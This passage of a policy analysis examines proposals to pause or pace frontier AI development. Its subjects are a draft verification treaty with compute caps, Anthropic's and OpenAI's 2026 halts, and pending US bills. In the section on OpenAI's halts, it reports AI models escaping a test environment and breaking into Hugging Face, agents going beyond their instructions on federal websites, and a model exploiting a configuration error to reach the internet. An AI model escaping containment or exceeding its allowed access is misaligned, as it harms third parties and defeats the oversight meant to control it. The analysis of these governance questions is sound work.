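Still, this is far more than outsiders could see of the Soviet biological programme, much of which looked like a pharmaceutical business. In the earlier cases, a halt on research was harder to check than a halt on use. AI is a partial exception because training the model, an early stage of the work, requires a very large building.

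### How a verified halt would work

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 relies on this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their plan has seven main parts:

1. The United States and China lead a coalition, with a council to govern it and a technical body to coordinate the checks. Other countries join, some of them in return for security or access to AI infrastructure.
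2. Members find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. They also track new chips as factories produce them.
3. Owners put any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building.
4. Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
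5. Inspectors with continuous access to the chips check whether they are running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the inspections.
6. Members outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify.
7. Members refuse to sell chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. They respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and with stronger action if those fail.

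The limits on chips and on training support each other. Suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum. Sixteen of them, the largest group allowed without monitoring, would then take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the threshold for needing approval. Reaching the cap of 10²⁴ would take them about two years.

The cap is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones at that scale.

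Research is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would have inspectors check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Whistleblowers can be slow, though. Mirzayanov exposed the Novichok programme after it had been running for about twenty years.

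Somebody would also have to define the forbidden research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, attempt this for a milder scheme that would limit how much computing power companies use to improve their models. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect rule, so they would treat doubtful activities as restricted. They note that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can still use their remaining computing power for safety work. As with gain-of-function research, a lot would depend on who applied the definition.

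The draft has conditions for ending the halt but no date. One possible condition is that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has a record of solving problems over several years. The halt might last for decades. It is much harder to ask a company to wait for a science to mature than to ask scientists, as Berg's group did, to wait for a conference the following February.

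Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the world would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would bear heavy costs. Inspections might also leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues still think that racing to superintelligence is worse in every way that matters, including the risk of authoritarian rule, because the winner might gain unrivalled power. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

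### Better methods, smaller training runs

A cap on the computing power used in training works only if computing power is a good guide to what a model can do. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, gives reason to think it is a worse guide than outsiders had believed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms.

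Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms, not just more computing power, and warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some powerful models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

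On the same assumption as before, about 13,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. Horinger has the equivalent of six times that many. A Chinese company that knew Anthropic's methods could therefore train such a model at one site, despite the gap in computing power. The gap would matter more for how many experiments it could run and customers it could serve.

The disclosure worried some people who favour a treaty. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the strongest may have used more computing power. Another commenter thought that covert projects would be easier than treaty designers had assumed, and that a pause could not last as long.

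How long a cap on computing power keeps a capability out of reach depends on how fast methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations will fit under a cap of 10²⁴ after log 100 / log *r* years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time until the capability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
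| The older estimate, which Scher and colleagues use | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | About 6 times | 2.6 years |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), low end | 16 times | 1.7 years |
| The same, high end | 60 times | 1.1 years |

The highest figures probably exaggerate the problem. They depend heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, that used an unusual amount of computing power for what they could do, which makes them easy to match with less. But even the slowest rate would make a fixed cap ineffective within five years. The draft aims for a much longer halt, so it would restrict research as well. It also warns of sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

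Limits based on other measurements have problems too. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But a second stage, reinforcement learning, can add a great deal of ability without changing this loss. According to Radar Digital, three successive Claude models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. Kaplan fears that a limit on loss alone would push developers into more reinforcement learning, with safety risks of its own. Some cloning laws had a similar problem, because they named a technique and scientists then invented another.

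None of this makes computing power irrelevant, because researchers need it to find better methods in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

With labour unchanged, cutting research computing power by 90% would slow progress by about 65%, since 0.1^0.45 is roughly 0.35. The exponents are uncertain, but the estimate suggests that a limit on all the computing power a company uses for research would be harder to get round than a cap on each training run, though it would not stop progress altogether.

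### Chemical inspectors and AI inspectors

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft AI treaty limits things that inspectors can measure and leaves small quantities alone.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | One tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals per country | 10²⁴ operations per training run |
| Amount exempt from routine checks | Under 100 g a year in a small research laboratory | Chips equal to sixteen H100s |
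| Routine checks | Visits to declared sites | Continuous access to chips in monitored buildings |
| If a member suspects cheating | Challenge inspection at any site | Challenge inspections, interviews and intelligence |
| What the limit can miss | A new poison that is not on the lists | A new method that needs less computing power |

The chemical weapons inspectors had an easier job in one respect. They mostly checked the destruction of old weapons that nobody needed any more, and that destruction was permanent. AI chips would remain in daily use for permitted work, so inspectors would have to keep watching, and a country that threw them out would still have the chips. Finding a large site would also prove very little, because Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers.

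Secrecy would also be harder to manage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes what METR found in the company's internal data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the published version, to avoid helping other developers. METR was a friendly evaluator that Anthropic had invited, but an inspector from a rival country might learn exactly the methods that the treaty was supposed to keep from spreading. American officials had similar fears in 1987, after the Soviet Union accepted inspections, but the chemical weapons negotiators still reached an agreement five years later.

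### Too different to compare?

One could argue that the five cases are no guide to AI, because AI systems already help to build their successors, whereas a cloned baby cannot improve the technique of cloning. If that led to recursive self-improvement, with AI doing most of the development work, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking, and a country that stopped first could lose far more than in any earlier case.

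The forbidden result is also harder to recognise in AI. He Jiankui knew that he was starting a pregnancy, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, so a developer might train one without realising it. AI is also a product as well as a research field, so a halt would disappoint many customers and shareholders, whereas governments could ban cloned babies without taking anything away from voters.

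These differences make a voluntary pause on the 1974 model look unlikely, but others favour restraint. None of the biological cases had anything like the chip supply, which a handful of companies control and outsiders can partly count. Most scientists in those fields also did not think that their own success might kill everyone. Anyone who rejects the precedents altogether must also give up the favourite example of those who oppose restraint, Soviet cheating in the 1970s, as evidence of what China would do.

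### Is the race argument itself mistaken?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that three false assumptions underlie many politicians' claim that a country must drop its safety rules to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said that without it the country would lose to China. The measure did not become law.

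The first assumption is that a country that moves fast gains a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That is a good reason not to give up safety for a few months' advantage, but it also means that a country that stopped would lose its lead within months, as opponents of a unilateral pause fear. The comparison also leaves out hardware. The American advantage in chips has lasted much longer than the advantage in models, so the United States could perhaps slow down somewhat without falling behind.

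The second is that regulation holds back innovation. Abiri points to research finding that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. American stem-cell research supports part of this, since scientists complained more about not knowing the rules than about the brief halt. However, Abiri is defending regulation, and a rule that makes a company test its model is very different from one that forbids training it. Evidence that regulation has small effects on competitiveness does not show that a halt would.

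The third assumption is that winning makes a country safer. Abiri argues that careless development gives enemies better tools for cyberattacks, propaganda and biological weapons, and in the longer run produces systems that nobody can control. If so, each country that rushes adds to the danger for all, including itself. This is the strongest of the three replies because it makes continuing alone less attractive. A government that accepted this argument would have reason to stop if others did, and perhaps even if they did not.

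Abiri's argument is weakest on recursive self-improvement. If AI systems speed up AI research, the leader might get so far ahead that rivals could no longer catch up by copying, which would make the first assumption true. The leader would also be the first to face the risk of being unable to control what it had built.

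## What has partial restraint in AI achieved so far, and what do the precedents suggest?

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each put off some of their most advanced work for weeks at a time. No law required it, and no other developer is known to have stopped in response. The companies used the time to repair their security, but by one estimate the steps Anthropic announced in November will delay dangerous AI by only a few weeks.

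### Early promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company that July.

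Berg's 1974 letter had fared much better, probably in part because he and his colleagues were giving up experiments they might have done themselves. Most signers of the 2023 letter did not train the largest models, so they were asking others to stop.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that making such commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's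 warning that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

A commenter on the forum LessWrong later put this reasoning into numbers, in a discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. Now add an invented figure of 90% for a world in which everyone slows down, and let *p* be the chance that the others join in. Slowing down is better for Anthropic when

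0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) > 0.8

which means that *p* must be more than two thirds. This is the assurance game again, and it fits Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that it would slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. The argument depends heavily on the gap between 80% and 60%. Every company can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, they all continue.

### OpenAI's two halts

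In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI developers signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, and "pacing" soon became the industry's preferred word. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the word "anodyne" and pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

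OpenAI did pause some training. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's written policy had committed it to pausing development at that point while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs continued.

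Anthropic had dropped a similar written rule six months earlier. It told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

The second halt came on 25 September. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. In September, a research model had also used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)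 appeared on 24 October, so the halt lasted about four weeks.

This halt held by the standard used for the earlier cases, because it lasted until OpenAI thought it had met its own condition, though nobody outside the company had to agree. The halt only postponed the work. In November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, the same level that had caused alarm over Astra in August.

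### Agreement in September

Between those two halts, the heads of several rival companies said that AI development should slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and added that progress would "still seem fast". The essay had a three-part plan:

1. Leading companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops.
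2. Companies and democratic governments would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. The United States would seek agreements with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first part at once. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it a "great idea" and said his company would do the same. Musk also supported slowing down. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or for an exemption from antitrust rules. Those rules limit what rival companies may agree among themselves, and an agreement to hold back products could look like a cartel.

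A few days after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", since it was ahead of China "by a lot". But Amodei later wrote that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence supported steps similar to placing evaluators inside companies.

Some people who wanted stricter rules objected to who was proposing them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics of the 1975 Asilomar conference had made a similar complaint about biologists writing rules for their own research, although those biologists were not about to raise money from investors.

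### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was holding back in three ways:

- It had put off pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.
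- It had paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported.

Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay in pretraining, and the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic was moving more than a hundred extra employees to safety work. Those employees and others had already found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

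The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require at first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not immediately punish the company for slowing down, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

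Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One LessWrong reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose such a trick. The outside evaluators might settle the question if they can see the original training schedule and are free to talk about it.

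A pause in releases also does not stop a company from using a model internally, where it could speed up AI research. The Geneva Protocol had a comparable gap because it banned only the use of poison gas.

### How much time does this buy?

A fixed waiting period slows research proportionally more as research gets faster. Suppose four successive models take 96, 48, 24 and 12 days to develop, because each helps develop the next. A 14-day wait after each model would add at most 56 days to the total of 180. It would lengthen the first step by 15% and more than double the last. The real delay would be smaller, since researchers could continue working with older models while they waited.

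Lifland (2026), who works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the delays with a much more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A 14-day wait that remained in force throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

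The six-week delay in pretraining probably achieves less, though it looks more impressive. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so by January it should have better methods for the postponed run.

Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of such a lead. Both descriptions can be fair, because a company can lose a good deal of commercial advantage without much changing when anyone builds a dangerous system. In that case, the delay would have sacrificed a lot for little extra time, although the security repairs may have made it worthwhile.

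### Has anyone followed?

OpenAI responded the same day with its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

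Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5, and a worse model that gave each one a probability of one in ten would score 10. Perplexity is closely related to the pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist had already proposed and, like that loss, it misses gains from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) also points out that Altman and Brockman did not suggest a first limit, a penalty or anyone to check compliance.

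| Measure | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic has done | What OpenAI has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | All leading companies must admit them | Agreed in October to an assessment by METR | Said it would follow |
| A wait before a new model helps to build others | 60–90 days at first | 14 days, as an experiment | No equivalent announced |
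| Limits on training | Government may block training that poses an unacceptable risk | Delayed its next pretraining run | Stopped training its most capable models for about four weeks |
| Limits on release | Government may block releases that pose an unacceptable risk | Paused general release of new frontier models | Released some models first to selected partners |

No other company is known to have matched Anthropic's waiting period or its delay in pretraining, though Anthropic had announced them only a week earlier. OpenAI had already carried out a comparable halt, but it did so after security failures and on its own timetable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

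The evaluators are the best example of one company's restraint spreading to others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this is supposed to work. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

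Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safety and the other towards superintelligence, and that competitors join both. He also doubts that even the safest company is close to safe enough. The first objection is serious because job applicants may reward a company for admitting evaluators but are less likely to reward it for falling behind.

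The Chinese company Moonshot has tried a different sort of restraint. When it released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so other people can try to train the missing skills back in.

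### Washington and Beijing

During Xi's visit in September, Trump agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and to coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The two governments also planned a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither step limits what anyone may build, but small exchanges have sometimes led to larger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on chemical weapons nine months before they agreed to stop making them. But Gorbachev already wanted to end the arms race, whereas Trump has said he wants to keep America's lead in AI.

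In a September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping someone make biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. An even harder one would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. But the limit would be harder to verify than those caps, because inspectors could count missiles, and there is no agreed way to measure the speed of self-improvement.

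On 6 December Amodei said the United States should not pause unless China did too. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes him as saying the chances of this were "very low" but "we should try". A worldwide pause might give researchers at least another year or two to work on safety. Amodei thought a more realistic outcome was a general slowdown in which democracies would adopt their own controls and restrict China's access to technology, while China would hold back because powerful AI could threaten the Communist Party.

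This was a slight change of emphasis. A week earlier, Amodei had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that careful companies can probably build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if China also stopped.

### A halt now, or no brakes at all

Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible without waiting for China, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

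The case for this plan depends on how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei seems to think that the right choices at home can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. If Lifland is right, the United States cannot get enough time by acting alone and needs an agreement with China.

The plan's main weakness is that Chinese officials might suspect an American pause was hiding secret work, just as many Soviet officials did not believe Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. A pause that foreign inspectors could check would be more convincing, but it could not begin immediately.

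Trump's case against slowing down is that America is winning and should stay ahead. That case would be stronger if America's lead were so small that any delay would lose it. A country that is well ahead has more room to take precautions, as Amodei argues and Mowshowitz agrees. But nobody knows in advance how much of a lead a country will need, and opponents of any limit can reasonably say that an advantage is easier to give up than to recover.

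### Speed limits in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison by the AI policy publication Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting the pace of AI development. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. But it is a discussion draft, and even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not apply until the middle of 2028 because of an 18-month delay. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER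 Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Amodei's proposal is more specific about speed. Companies could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. A company that followed these rules could still be sued if it carelessly caused harm.

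Amodei wants a clear process for blocking models so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. The gain-of-function rules support Lifland's doubt, because they always involved disputed judgements.

Lifland would prefer to limit the total computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator could then spend less time deciding whether each model was safe, but would still have to decide what counted as research.

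### Designing a better limit

A limit is easier to accept if it covers no more than it needs to. Berg's letter covered only two types of experiment, and Anthropic's waiting period restricts only one use of a new model. But it is hard to decide which models the wait should cover. If it applied only to improvements of more than 10%, a company could release ten improvements of 3% each and end up 34% ahead without waiting. The company also has a strong incentive to judge its new model a modest advance, much as the NIH judged that the Wuhan grant fell outside its funding pause.

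People will also stop more readily if they know what would let them start again. The biologists of 1974 had a date to wait for, whereas OpenAI was waiting until it felt confident. A condition for restarting would be more credible if it involved a public test and an outside judge, such as METR or a government agency. But nobody yet has a reliable test of whether an advanced AI will do what people intend. A condition that is too demanding could also turn a short pause into a very long one, as happened with the 2014 funding pause on gain-of-function research, which lasted more than three years.

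National rules should also apply to a country's companies when they work abroad. The NIH could penalise Martin Cline for unauthorised treatments in Israel and Italy because Cline still wanted its grants. An American law could similarly cover an American company wherever it trains its models, so the company could not avoid the limit by renting a data centre in another country. The law could do much less about researchers who resign and join a foreign company. The Dutch biologists who took their recombinant DNA work abroad could do so without moving a laboratory.

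Controlling a scarce input also helps. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this with its one-tonne limit on the most dangerous chemicals. Advanced chips could be that input for AI, and Amodei supports three bills meant to tighten controls on them. However, the convention's limits did not prevent the Salisbury poisoning, because a poisoning requires so little of the chemical. Better training methods could likewise make a small number of chips more dangerous each year. Someone who steals a finished model does not need to train one, which is a good reason for Anthropic to have spent part of its delay protecting its model weights.

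People need a safe way to report violations. No scientist who knew of He Jiankui's plan is known to have reported it, and Russia prosecuted Vil Mirzayanov for exposing the Novichok programme. Employees of AI companies need legal protection and a named office to contact, preferably one that can also take reports from foreign researchers. The new hotline connects the US and Chinese governments, so it would not help an engineer whose own government was breaking the rules. Evaluators inside companies could notice problems earlier, but a company can ask them to leave as long as the arrangement is voluntary.

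The safest limits to adopt first are those worth having even if every rival continues. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is the best precedent, because the United States had little use for them. For an AI company, fixing 18,000 security problems and stopping its agents from breaking into other people's computers are also worthwhile whatever rivals do. But these measures do little to slow the race. Nixon also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while an AI company that gives up its lead has no comparable protection. A limit strict enough to delay AI development by years would probably be worth adopting only if others accepted it too.
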